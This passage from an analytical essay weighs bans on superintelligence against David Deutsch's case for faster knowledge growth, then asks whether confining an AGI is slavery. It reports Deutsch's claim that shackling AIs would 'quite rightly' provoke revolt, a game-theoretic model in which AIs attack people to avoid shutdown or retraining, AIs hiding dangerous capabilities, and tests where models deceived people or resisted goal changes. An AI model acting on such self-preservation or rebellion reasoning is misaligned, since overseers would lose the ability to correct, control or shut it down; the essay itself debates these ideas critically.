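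Such a ban has an advantage over threshold policies in guarding against unknown problems, because it does not depend on anyone predicting how a superintelligence would go wrong. That makes it a fully general safeguard. But somebody still has to decide which systems it covers. The bill includes any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. This is a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. Reason magazine raised this objection in a November 2026 article titled *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

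A low bar serves a purpose if the first superintelligence would be fatal, because the law must then stop developers well before they build one. But a low bar also means giving up useful systems that may not be dangerous. A second definition in the bill covers AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. This definition is closer to the real fear, but regulators might find it very difficult to test for this ability, and an AI that had it could have reason to hide it.

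Other parts of the bill fit the argument for a ban less well. A new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands, but this protects only against dangers that people have described. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody could count on destroying one once it was running, so that power would be useful mainly against systems that met the law's broad definition but were not superintelligent.

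A ban would have to be enforced nearly worldwide, because a single secret project could cause the disaster. Opponents warn that a ban might push developers to work in secret, with fewer precautions. Supporters can answer that advanced AI has so far required huge numbers of specialised chips, which are difficult to hide, though better algorithms could reduce the number needed.

The proposals also differ on whether the prohibition should ever end. The Future of Life Institute would not lift it until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely. They would have to reach that agreement without building one, through theory and experiments on weaker systems. If researchers can learn enough from those experiments to justify lifting the ban, the first critical try is less of a leap than Yudkowsky believes. If they cannot, a temporary ban might last indefinitely, unless someone found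 a theory good enough to replace the missing experience.

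## The case for faster growth of knowledge

People who would ban superintelligence until scientists understand it have to explain how scientists will gain that understanding. Deutsch thinks that restricting technology slows learning, and that slow learning is itself dangerous. Problems that nobody has prepared for will arrive whether or not anyone builds a new machine, and a society survives them only if it learns how to solve them in time.

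He has argued this in a 2005 talk at a TED conference in Oxford, in the chapter on optimism in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and in the essay *Optimism, Pessimism and Cynicism*. The argument has four main steps:

1. What people come to know will affect what happens, and nobody can predict future knowledge. So nobody can foresee all the problems that people will face.
2. People can prevent a problem only if they know what to prevent.
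3. Against all other problems, the only protection is a general ability to put things right once they have gone wrong. That ability consists of knowledge and wealth.
4. Knowledge and wealth come from progress, so slowing progress leaves people less able to deal with the problems that no precaution would have stopped.

Deutsch doesn't object to preventing a known disaster when avoiding it costs less than suffering it. But he thinks prevention can't be the whole policy. He says that if doctors stopped looking for cures and only taught people how to avoid being punched on the nose, they would achieve very little prevention or cure.

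His main example in the talk is global warming. He thought it was probably too late to avoid the problem even before anyone knew about it, and that the emissions treaty of the time would only postpone it a little, at great expense. He wanted far more work on cooling the planet, perhaps with mirrors in space, and on living with higher temperatures. When the science journalist John Horgan asked him about climate change in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he ranked geoengineering first, protecting people from the effects of climate second, and prevention by cutting emissions third.

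Deutsch defines "wealth", in the third step, as the range of physical changes that people can bring about, so a country with good laboratories, steelworks and spare electricity is wealthy whatever problem it meets. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, he said that fundamental knowledge "can protect us from things that we don't yet know about" more than knowledge aimed at a specific purpose can.

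The history of AIDS shows what he means. In 1970, biologists discovered the enzyme that certain viruses use to copy their genes into a cell's DNA. Nobody could have taken precautions against AIDS then, since doctors first described it in 1981. But because of the earlier discovery, researchers could identify the virus responsible within about two years, and the first drug against it, approved in 1987, blocked this enzyme. The same history shows the weakness of relying on repair, since highly effective treatment came only in 1996, after several million people had died.

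### What nobody can predict

Deutsch takes his first step from the philosopher Karl Popper, who used it against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let people work out its inevitable next stages. Popper at first thought he had shown only that historicism was a poor method, but according to *Can we predict the future course of history*, he later claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

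The argument depends mainly on the second premise. A teacher can predict what a pupil will discover next week because the teacher already knows it, but humanity has no such teacher. Anyone who could state a future discovery in full today would already have made it. Deutsch gives the example of a forecaster in 1900 trying to predict how people would produce energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could be a source of power. Even a forecaster who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming might have predicted that people would burn much less coal and oil and that the planet would not warm, without foreseeing the environmental movement that later turned many people against nuclear power.

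This argument rules out less prediction than people sometimes think. Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and he ruled out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects the result. Mises Wire mentions a similar defense of Marx against the argument, that he described tendencies and did not claim they were inevitable. Most warnings about AI are also conditional, since they concern what will happen if developers build a certain kind of system by certain methods.

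Popper's logic also allows people to predict that they will learn something without predicting what it will be. In 1990, the planners of the Human Genome Project could not have written down the sequence of human DNA, but they expected to have it in about fifteen years, and the project finished slightly early. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a critical discussion of one of his talks, makes the related point that a spectator who can't predict a strong chess program's moves can still predict that it will beat a weak player. If AI resembles the chess program in this respect, people might have good reason to expect to lose control of it without knowing how that would happen.

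Deutsch would call that a prophecy unless a good explanation supported it. He accepts forecasts that follow from the best available explanation. For example, he told Walker that astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars, although people might one day learn how to move the planet and decide to do so. So the chess comparison can't settle by itself whether to expect loss of control. That depends on whether the explanations for expecting it are good.

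His claim about probability goes further than Popper's argument. In a passage that Zender quotes, he says that where new knowledge will significantly affect what happens, no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome". He therefore rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He accepts probabilities for impacts by objects from the asteroid belt, because astronomers understand the process that produces them, but not for impacts by objects from outside the solar system.

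This is a useful warning against treating a forecaster's guess as a measurement. But a government dividing its money between vaccines, asteroid defence and AI safety still has to judge which danger deserves more, and the logical argument about future discoveries doesn't show that all such judgements are equally good.

### The precautionary principle turned on itself

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch applies the precautionary principle to itself. Past civilisations were poor, their technology was feeble and their explanations of the world were full of mistakes. Deutsch compares their caution about innovation to a blindfold on a sailor in dangerous waters. People today can't be sure that their own knowledge has no dangerous gaps. He argues that if they want to be cautious, they should follow the policy that would always have helped in the past, which is to innovate.

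Deutsch supports this with examples from history. Derek Sivers, in notes on *The Beginning of Infinity*, records the claim that virtually all civilisations destroyed by disasters could have survived with a little more knowledge, such as better hygiene, farming, weapons or political institutions, and that very few could have saved themselves by being more careful about new ideas. Deutsch told Walker that several other human species could also create explanations, since they made campfires, and that all are extinct. He added that creating too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed a civilisation.

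Deutsch rejects the belief that everything will turn out well. He calls it "blind optimism", which means acting as if one knew that bad outcomes will not happen. He uses "blind pessimism" for the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe, according to Bizcommunity, and identifies it with the precautionary principle. This describes only the strong form of the principle. The weak form doesn't require avoiding everything unproven, so most of his criticism doesn't apply to it.

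He objects that blind pessimism is too optimistic about the safety of existing practices. A shipbuilder who keeps to old designs because a new one might sink assumes that the old ones have no unforeseen dangers. Existing ignorance can also cause unforeseen disasters, so refusing to innovate exposes people to some of these disasters and deprives them of the means to recover.

Deutsch also argues that an innovation can do only finite harm as long as it does not destroy the growth of knowledge, while the good it can do has no limit. People who fear superintelligence believe it might well fail this condition by ending the growth of human knowledge. The argument is a reason against general caution about innovation, but it leaves open whether a particular technology is an exception.

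History supports Deutsch's claim about excessive scientific knowledge less than he suggests. His record includes civilisations and species that died, and it does show that ignorance kills. But the claim about excessive knowledge draws on a period in which hardly anyone had the means to destroy everything. Governments have had nuclear weapons only since 1945, and if they had used them to end civilisation, nobody would now be consulting the record. Sivers's notes also give "fire and the sword" as a common cause of ruin. These were technologies, so the attackers' knowledge helped to kill the victims, even though the victims also lacked knowledge that would have saved them.

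Deutsch answers that open societies tend to learn faster than violent ones. Readers of *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* debated this. One cited the European conquest of North America as a victory for violent expansion. Another replied that Nazi Germany had damaged its own science by driving out physicists such as Albert Einstein and Hans Bethe, and the first reader conceded that case. The advantage Deutsch describes seems real over long periods, but it doesn't guarantee that an open society will be the first to make a particular weapon.

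### The letter he would not sign

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter said that developers should build powerful AI systems only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. This position is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle.

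Deutsch declined to sign. He read the letter as demanding that people make nothing whose effects they cannot prophesy, and that they start by giving totalitarian governments and criminals a chance to catch up. He expected AI to cause problems, but saw no reason why people wouldn't still face them six months later, "only worse". He thought they would also have lost six months of benefits and, eventually, some lives. He also complained that the letter confused AI with AGI, which he believed would be a person.

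Deutsch compared the situation to Charles Darwin's long delay in publishing the theory of evolution. He wrote that Darwin was right that the theory would have profound and unpredictable effects, which could include a risk to civilisation, but wrong to wait.

The objection about competitors is strong, and the letter's demand that the pause include all the main developers only partly addresses it. The claim that the problems would be no smaller after six months is weaker. The letter asked developers and independent experts to spend the time on safety work, which would also have created knowledge. Deutsch himself holds that knowledge is what solves problems, so he would have to show that researchers would have learned more about these problems by continuing to train larger models. That may have been true in 2023. Even Amodei thinks the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much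 from a pause.

In *The Bright Side*, Deutsch praises optimism with a story that fits awkwardly with his reply. A king sentences a man to death, but reprieves him when he promises to teach the king's favourite horse to talk within a year. When a fellow prisoner asks why he made the promise, he says that a lot can happen in a year: the king might die, the prisoner might die, "Or the horse might talk!" Deutsch's point is that the prisoner may find a solution he could not have planned for, such as a conjuring trick or an argument that changes the king's mind. But he can look for one only because he has bargained for a delay. The delay helps him because it postpones the danger without slowing his thinking, and it is an open question whether a pause in AI could do the same.

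### Resilience, experiment and defence

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted resilience with anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers. He thought anticipation made sense when people could predict a danger well and had a safe remedy. When the danger was speculative and the remedy might itself do harm, he preferred resilience, which meant keeping resources free to deal with whatever happened.

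Wildavsky objected to what he called trial without error, a rule that nobody may try anything until they know it will do no harm. People discover many harms only by trying things, so the rule would prevent them from discovering those harms. He argued that people should accept small dangers to discover and reduce large ones. He also held that richer societies are generally safer, because they can afford sound buildings, hospitals and food reserves, which help in many different emergencies. Regulations that make a society poorer can therefore lead to deaths, even if each prevents some accidents.

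Deutsch puts more weight on scientific explanation, and Wildavsky on many people running small, separate experiments. Keeping experiments separate is hard with advanced AI. A thousand farmers who each try a different seed will lose little of the total harvest to any one mistake, but a million companies using copies of the same model are all running one experiment. A fault in the model may affect all of them at once.

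Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist movement, turned this attitude into a rule, the proactionary principle, first published in 2004. It treats the freedom to innovate as valuable in itself and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Under the principle, regulators must count the benefits that a restriction would prevent as well as the harm, and must deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones. More complains that European authorities kept their limits on hormone-treated beef after the World Trade Organization found that the studies they preferred did not show a real danger.

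More's principle relies on weighing probable harms against probable benefits, a kind of calculation that Deutsch thinks is impossible where new knowledge matters. It offers little guidance on unknown problems, since nobody can include them in the calculation, and its rule about hypothetical threats would rank them last. It mainly makes regulators justify the losses that caution causes, and a supporter of limits on AI could accept that requirement.

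Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, wants to speed up progress selectively. In the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defensive, among other things. Inventors would concentrate on technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as air filters and rapid vaccines against epidemics, secure software, and tools that help the public judge whether a claim is true. Many of these are general safeguards. Clean indoor air, for example, protects against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet.

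Unlike Deutsch, Buterin takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and he wants a way to slow AI development if needed. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that governments prepare ways to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, large AI chips could stop working unless international bodies approved them every week. Buterin wants the delay to give people time to prepare, so his proposal, too, uses delay to allow more learning.

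As Deutsch's argument makes plain, selective acceleration is difficult because someone has to predict which technologies will turn out to be defensive. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024), gives several reasons to doubt that this is easy. Relativity and particle physics looked entirely beneficial before anyone saw that they made nuclear weapons possible. Researchers who wanted to prevent pandemics published the genomes of animal viruses in a list ranked by threat, which might also help someone start a pandemic. The FBI concluded that the person who posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, was an army scientist who worked on defences against it.

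Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a conclusion like Wildavsky's by a different argument. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. Factories took about forty years to replace steam power with electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers before the new machines paid off. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread through the economy over decades for similar reasons, however quickly researchers improved it, so people would have time to notice problems and adapt.

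They recommend resilience over keeping advanced AI in a few hands, because they think such concentration would create single points of failure. If one company's safeguards were the main protection against misuse, everyone would be exposed when those safeguards failed. They would put more of the protection where the harm would occur, for example by improving software security and strengthening public health systems.

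Their optimism depends on AI being adopted slowly, while Deutsch wants knowledge to grow faster. The two views are compatible if institutions adopt AI slowly while science advances quickly, but they would conflict if AI began to change the world faster than people could respond. Slow adoption also protects people only from dangers that arise through adoption. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers during the company's own work, before any customer had to reorganize its work to use them.

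### Knowing the kind of harm

Even if nobody can list every future problem, people often know enough about a kind of harm to prepare for it. The forecaster of 1900 could not have predicted nuclear power, but could have read the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6 degrees. Arrhenius liked the idea of a warmer Sweden, but he had described the mechanism and roughly estimated the effect many decades before it became a political problem.

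Deutsch's talk is wrong about a later part of this history. He says that in the 1970s the best available science predicted a new ice age that would kill billions of people. In 2008, Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck published a count of scientific papers from 1965 to 1979, which found 7 that predicted cooling and 44 that predicted warming. Climate change is therefore a poor example of a problem that nobody could foresee, since for much of the period it was a known problem that most people ignored.

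That kind of neglect may be as dangerous as ignorance. Mindplex's *The Big One* (2026) opposes the fashionable attacks on the precautionary principle and argues that the greatest danger is to foresee a catastrophe "and still fail to act". Its example is a deadly virus that people breathe out before they have symptoms. Not knowing which virus it will be is no reason to delay improving ventilation.

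Deutsch's recommendations fit this pattern. He told Walker that far too few people are working on countermeasures against artificial pandemics, and that engineers should already be developing the knowledge to build nuclear-powered spaceships that could intercept an asteroid from an unexpected direction. Both prepare for broad kinds of harm that people have already described. His second step should therefore be qualified to say that people must know something about what to prevent, but often not much. Preparation also doesn't always mean slowing anything down, and on this point he has a good reply to those who equate safety with restriction.

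General descriptions of a danger do become less useful as a system becomes more capable. People who expect "a new virus that spreads through the air" can prepare filters and masks, but people who expect "an AI that outwits its keepers in a way they have not thought of" have much less guidance on what to build, beyond keeping it away from the outside world.

### Soluble, but in time?

Deutsch wants people to carve two sentences in stone: "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble". The second means that if the laws of physics allow a solution, only lack of knowledge can prevent people from achieving it. People may still not find the solution before the problem kills them. In the talk, Deutsch says survival depends on "whether we create the relevant knowledge in time". *The Bright Side* similarly allows that the laws of physics may forbid people to eliminate an evil in a given time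 with the resources they have.

In practice, whether a problem is solved in time may matter more than whether it can be solved in principle. If future knowledge is unpredictable, so is when a solution will arrive. Popper's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a solution before the disaster, and it counts against confidence in repair as much as against confidence in prevention.

His fourth step also accounts for how faster progress helps people solve problems, but not for the problems it causes. Suppose that each century brings one natural problem that could destroy civilisation and four more caused by new technology, and that people fail to solve one in 50 of them in time. They would then suffer an average of 0.1 fatal failures a century. If progress ran twice as fast and caused eight such problems a century, the total would rise from five to nine, and people would be safer only if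 they failed to solve fewer than one in 90.

Deutsch would refuse to assign probabilities to such things, but his conclusion depends on some comparison of this sort. Past civilisations faced plagues, droughts and invasions whether or not they innovated, so more knowledge would nearly always have helped them. Their example is a weaker guide for a civilisation that creates more of its dangers itself.

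Deutsch partly answers this in his reply to Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white and do good, but a black one would destroy the civilisation that drew it, so a civilisation that keeps drawing will eventually be ruined. Deutsch told Walker that the comparison is mistaken because every white ball reduces the number of black ones. An invention that would have been fatal in one century may be harmless in the next because people have learned how to defend against it.

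Nielsen also finds the urn misleading, for much the same reason. Smallpox used as a weapon would be far more dangerous to a population without immunity or vaccines than to one with both. But he thinks some discoveries may be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against whatever else people had invented. His extreme example, which he considers implausible, is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He finds tiny machines that copy themselves out of control more worrying. If such discoveries exist, more beneficial inventions would not remove the danger, and faster progress would bring people to them sooner.

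Nielsen sympathises with much of Deutsch's outlook. He borrows the phrase "the beginning of infinity" for the range of good futures still open to people. He thinks there is often "a type of hubris in pessimism", because pessimists mistake not knowing a solution for there being none. When he was growing up, his teachers warned him that acid rain, the ozone hole or nuclear war would probably kill him. People then dealt with several of these dangers in ways very few had expected. He calls this just-in-time safety, and considers it frightening and remarkably successful.

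Unlike Deutsch, he asks what makes repair happen. He describes a "safety loop", in which people notice a harm and someone has a strong reason to correct it. The loop works quickly when a product visibly hurts its buyers. Early refrigerators sometimes leaked ammonia and killed people, so manufacturers changed to CFCs. The loop works badly when the harm is slow, hard to see or spread over everyone, like CFCs' damage to the ozone layer. Buyers had no reason to demand a safer refrigerator, because each refrigerator did so little harm.

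Governments repaired that damage with a treaty that replaced CFCs worldwide. Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, supported the change after some hesitation, partly because it had started looking for substitutes more than ten years earlier. This is a success for Deutsch's policy, since chemists had to discover the problem and then invent alternatives. But the repair included a ban, and the repair worked because the damage was slow enough to leave time for that ban.

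Nielsen thinks the market will supply some kinds of AI safety and neglect others. It will supply systems that do as customers ask, because customers want them, but this also makes AI more attractive and so speeds up its development. He therefore wants safety and capability to advance together, with institutions paying for the protection that companies have no reason to provide. His essay leaves open whether people should slow down radically or carry on into a world of superintelligent machines. He writes that a motorcyclist who sees a chasm ahead should normally brake, but one who is too close and going too fast may do better to jump. Häggström's driver near the Grand Canyon cannot jump across, so the two disagree partly about whether people could reach a world of superintelligent machines safely.

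### An airliner's first flight

Deutsch allows some caution in using new technology. He thinks a new airliner should not carry passengers on its first flight. Leaving the seats empty limits the number of deaths even if nobody knows what might fail. It also costs little and does not stop anyone from building the aircraft or learning from it.

This concession allows a good deal of staged testing. By the same reasoning, an AI company could try a model in a sandbox, release it to a few users first, or wait a short time before relying on it for important work. The American moon landing, which *The Bright Side* praises as an optimistic leap into the unknown, was also done in stages. NASA flew its spacecraft without a crew, then sent astronauts around the Moon, then took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface before anyone landed. But Deutsch's argument rules out demanding proof of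 safety before the first flight, or halting with no plan to learn anything.

The difficult case is a halt that does have such a plan. The de Havilland Comet, which Nielsen uses as an example of the safety loop, was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. Its makers tested it for almost three years before it entered service in 1952. In January 1954, one broke up over the Mediterranean, and the airline grounded the rest. Investigators thought fire was the most likely cause. Engineers made changes to guard against fire and several other possible causes, and flights resumed in March although no one had found the real fault. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up, killing all 21 people on board.

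This time the Comets stayed on the ground while engineers put a complete fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Every manufacturer could then use the result. The fault appeared only after many flights, so carrying passengers did teach people something that years of testing had missed. But they learned the cause while the aircraft were grounded, and people died because the aircraft had gone back into service too early. A follower of Deutsch could approve of both the first flights and the second grounding, since each created knowledge.

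The comparison with test flights depends on the people outside the aircraft being safe. A test pilot accepts the risk, and a crash leaves nearly everyone else alive to study the wreckage. If an AI could cause ruin on its first run, everyone would be a passenger, and the rule against carrying passengers on test flights would forbid running it. Deutsch avoids that conclusion partly because he does not think a machine able to cause such ruin would be a mere machine.

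## Whether confining a thinking machine would create the danger

Deutsch thinks that a machine able to outwit humanity would have to invent new explanations of the world, and that anything capable of this is a person. Confining the machine would then mean imprisoning a person. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), a conversation with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, he said that researchers who seek ways of "shackling the AIs" will slow the growth of knowledge and very likely, and "quite rightly", provoke a slave revolt.

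This argument is that containment would create danger, whereas his argument from unforeseen problems is that containment is a weak defence. It combines a moral claim, that confining a thinking machine is slavery, with a prediction that the machine would rebel. Either could be true without the other. A machine could be confined unjustly and never escape, and one that nobody has wronged could still have reasons to break out.

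Deutsch does not extend the objection to ordinary software. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Siskin's summary of one of Deutsch's talks, reports his view that AGIs are people but that AI, as a computer program, is "the opposite of AGI". Deutsch uses "AGI" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean a machine that could decide, as a person can, that a game is not worth playing, instead of only pursuing the goal its makers gave it, as a chess program does.

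### Universal explainers

Deutsch starts from Alan Turing's discovery that a single machine can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough memory and time. Deutsch infers that brains and computers can differ only in speed, memory and the programs they run. People already extend their memory with writing and their speed with computers, and he expects them to add brain implants later.

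He then claims that human minds run a special kind of program that can create and criticise explanations without limit. He calls anything with this ability a universal explainer, and says it can come to understand whatever can be understood. An AGI would be another universal explainer. It might have more speed and memory, but people could in principle follow any thought it had.

Turing's result supports only the part of the argument about hardware. A laptop running only a chess program has universal hardware but can't discuss poetry. Deutsch accepts this, and guesses that a chimpanzee's brain could run a human mind if someone could install one. So the argument depends on whether human minds have an unlimited program, and whether it's impossible for a mind to have such a program only in part.

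The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts both. In the interview *David Deutsch*, he pointed out that more than a fifth of Americans in one national survey could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch replied that this reflects culture and choice, much as a man may never learn Mandarin even though his brain is capable of it. Patel then mentioned that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured factor might explain this, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. That is possible, but he had no particular factor to offer, and the correlation is easier to explain if people inherit some differences in mental ability.

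Patel also described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, apparently testing a theory about how doors open. Deutsch attributed this to a sophisticated inherited program that can deal with unfamiliar surroundings, and said a cat cannot tell a story. Patel rejected the whole hypothesis in a written reply, *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (2022), because it "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid".

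If creativity comes in degrees, some minds may be far more creative than ours, and there may be no definite point at which a machine becomes a person. This would weaken Deutsch's claim that people and AGIs will always be equals. But it would not make slavery acceptable, since nobody thinks that clever people have the right to enslave less clever ones.

Even if Deutsch is right about universality, his claim concerns what people could eventually understand, and a conflict may not give them enough time. In the comments under *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, Häggström (2022) jokes that by the same logic he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. A reader answered that Deutsch had never claimed that universality protects people from extermination. That is true, but Deutsch did write that people and AIs would be equal "in every important sense", which surely includes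 the ability to win a war. One of Deutsch's followers, quoted in the same comments, estimates that an AGI with a thousand times the computing power of a brain would be roughly as good as a thousand people. The follower seems to find this reassuring, but a thousand people with one purpose and no need to sleep could be very dangerous.

### Morality and the correction of errors

Deutsch also expects an AGI's morality to improve along with its other knowledge. In his view, people are born with likes and dislikes and soon begin to revise them, keeping what survives criticism. For example, parachutists have turned the inborn human fear of heights into a source of fun, and other people choose to be celibate. He told Harris that many people wrongly imagine morality as a set of rules built on a fundamental desire that can never change.

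Deutsch applies this to any creative machine, even one without consciousness. Such a machine would have to decide what to do, so it would need a morality. It would start with ours, because its makers have no other culture to give it, and then change whatever it considered mistaken. He compares it to a teenager whose ideas differ from their parents', and thinks adults should argue with it and learn from it when it is right.

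Harris objected that these teenagers might think a million times faster than their parents, and so fit 20,000 years of scheming into a week. Deutsch replied that they would first have to be only one year ahead, and would then want to take everyone else along. People could also use the same technology to speed up their own brains. But at a million times human speed, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds. Parents could not finish one conversation in that time, so Deutsch's answer depends on brain implants being ready first. Harris doubted that they would be, because building a superintelligence may be easier than connecting one to a brain.

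Harris then raised Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and which uses the atoms in people's bodies. Deutsch thought a superintelligence was unlikely to run short of atoms. But when Harris asked whether any deep principle prevents people from building such an AI, Deutsch answered "No". He had already conceded that society's safeguards against it are imperfect. He expects a good culture to produce good AIs, but that is a prediction about what people will do, and he thinks it quite possible that they will fail.

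### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An AI could therefore understand why people object to its killing them and still prefer making paper clips to keeping them alive.

The dispute with Deutsch is about what counts as an error. To correct a mistake, a mind needs a standard for recognising it. The paper-clip AI would correct its mistakes about metal and factories, because they would reduce its output of paper clips, but it would not regard making paper clips as a mistake. Deutsch denies that a creative mind could work this way, because its standards are also ideas that it can criticise. His examples show that people revise inborn desires. But the parachutist gives up an old fear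 for the sake of fun, which people also want, and an AI might have no such second desire. Revision also does not always make people kinder. Educated people, including some great philosophers, defended slavery for many centuries.

The thesis is only that a mind with terrible goals is possible, and Deutsch conceded this to Harris. The remaining dispute is over how likely developers are to build one. Supporters of boxing don't have to think it likely, because even a small chance of ruin may justify a barrier. But they also have to weigh the harm a barrier would do if it provoked a friendly machine.

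### Upbringing, quarantine and slavery

Deutsch's followers often call alignment slavery, as well as confinement. The one quoted under Häggström's post calls friendly AI "an AGI with built-in mind control". Häggström replies that, by that reasoning, parents who raise their children to behave well are enslaving them. When a reader protested that an aligned AGI would not have goals of its own, Häggström answered that nobody does in that sense, since people get their goals from their genes, upbringing and surroundings.

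This is a good reply to the follower, but a weaker one to Deutsch, who expects people to pass on their values to an AGI. He objects to preventing the AGI from changing those values later. Parents can teach a child honesty, but they cannot prevent the grown child from rejecting it. Some alignment researchers would like to prevent a machine from rejecting the values it is given, and the comparison with upbringing does not extend to that.

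Confinement needs a different comparison, because a box limits what a mind can do without necessarily changing what it thinks. Governments sometimes confine people who have done nothing wrong. When the Apollo 11 astronauts returned from the Moon in 1969, NASA quarantined them for about two and a half weeks in case they had brought back an unknown microbe. Few people would call this slavery, because the astronauts had agreed to it, knew when it would end, and were not forced to work for their keepers. A short period of testing could meet some of these conditions even if the AI were a person, but a company that confined such an AI indefinitely and sold its work would meet none of them.

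### Trade instead of captivity

An AI might resist the people confining it even if it isn't a person and doesn't resent them, because almost any goal is harder to achieve while confined and impossible after a shutdown. Salib and Goldstein (2026) build a model of conflict on this reasoning in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They assume only that an AI has goals people don't share, can plan strategically, and is strong enough to have some chance in a conflict with people, whether or not it is conscious. They cite tests in which existing AI models deceived people or resisted attempts to change their goals.

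In their model, people and AIs can each attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or keeping it under total control, so a permanent box would count as one. The payoffs under present law, with the human payoff first, are:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **People leave AIs alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

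This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side is peaceful, attacking earns 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, fighting back earns 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful.

A promise of peace would not help, because if either side broke it, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. Such a right burdens people without benefiting them, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it later. Salib and Goldstein propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each such trade is small enough for a court to enforce, and in the model it gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side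 has a total of 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The AI is neither so weak that people can easily control it nor so strong that it could defeat them at almost no cost.
- People still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might even if AIs were better at every task, because an AI could gain by leaving less valuable work to people and spending its own time on what it does best. This fails if keeping people alive uses up energy that the AI needs more.
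- The trading has no fixed end. A side that knew which trade was the last would have no later trades to lose by attacking.
- Both sides value later gains almost as much as present ones.

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out, and say that adding it would generally just mean more trades were needed. With their payoffs, this is true only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. If each trade were worth 0.1 percent less to a side than the one before, all its future trades together would be worth no more than 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and attacking a peaceful opponent would still be worth more. A discount below 0.06 percent may be realistic if AIs and people make thousands of trades a day, but an AI that expected its owners to replace it next month would have little reason to wait.

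Even when all the assumptions hold, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better by fighting than by trading. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would signal peaceful intentions and help both sides settle on trade. They cite cases in which commerce seems to have reduced violence, such as Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries. But those groups could not copy themselves or become many times more capable within a few years.

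An AI that became much stronger might use its earnings to prepare for war and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein accept that people would then have lost their chance to win an earlier fight. They still favour rights because, in their model, a moderately strong AI without rights attacks almost at once, so the worst that rights can do is delay the conflict. A defender of boxing would dispute that premise and say that good barriers can keep an AI weak enough to control. Rights and boxing are also hard to combine, since an AI that trades freely with the public is barely confined.

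### Mathematics and personhood

Deutsch's followers need not object morally to strict limits on today's AI, because they think it is not a person and current methods will never make it one. They say it rearranges what people have already written and cannot create new explanations. *AGI isn't close*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI can solve only a finite set of problems and cannot, on its own, solve problems that have not existed before.

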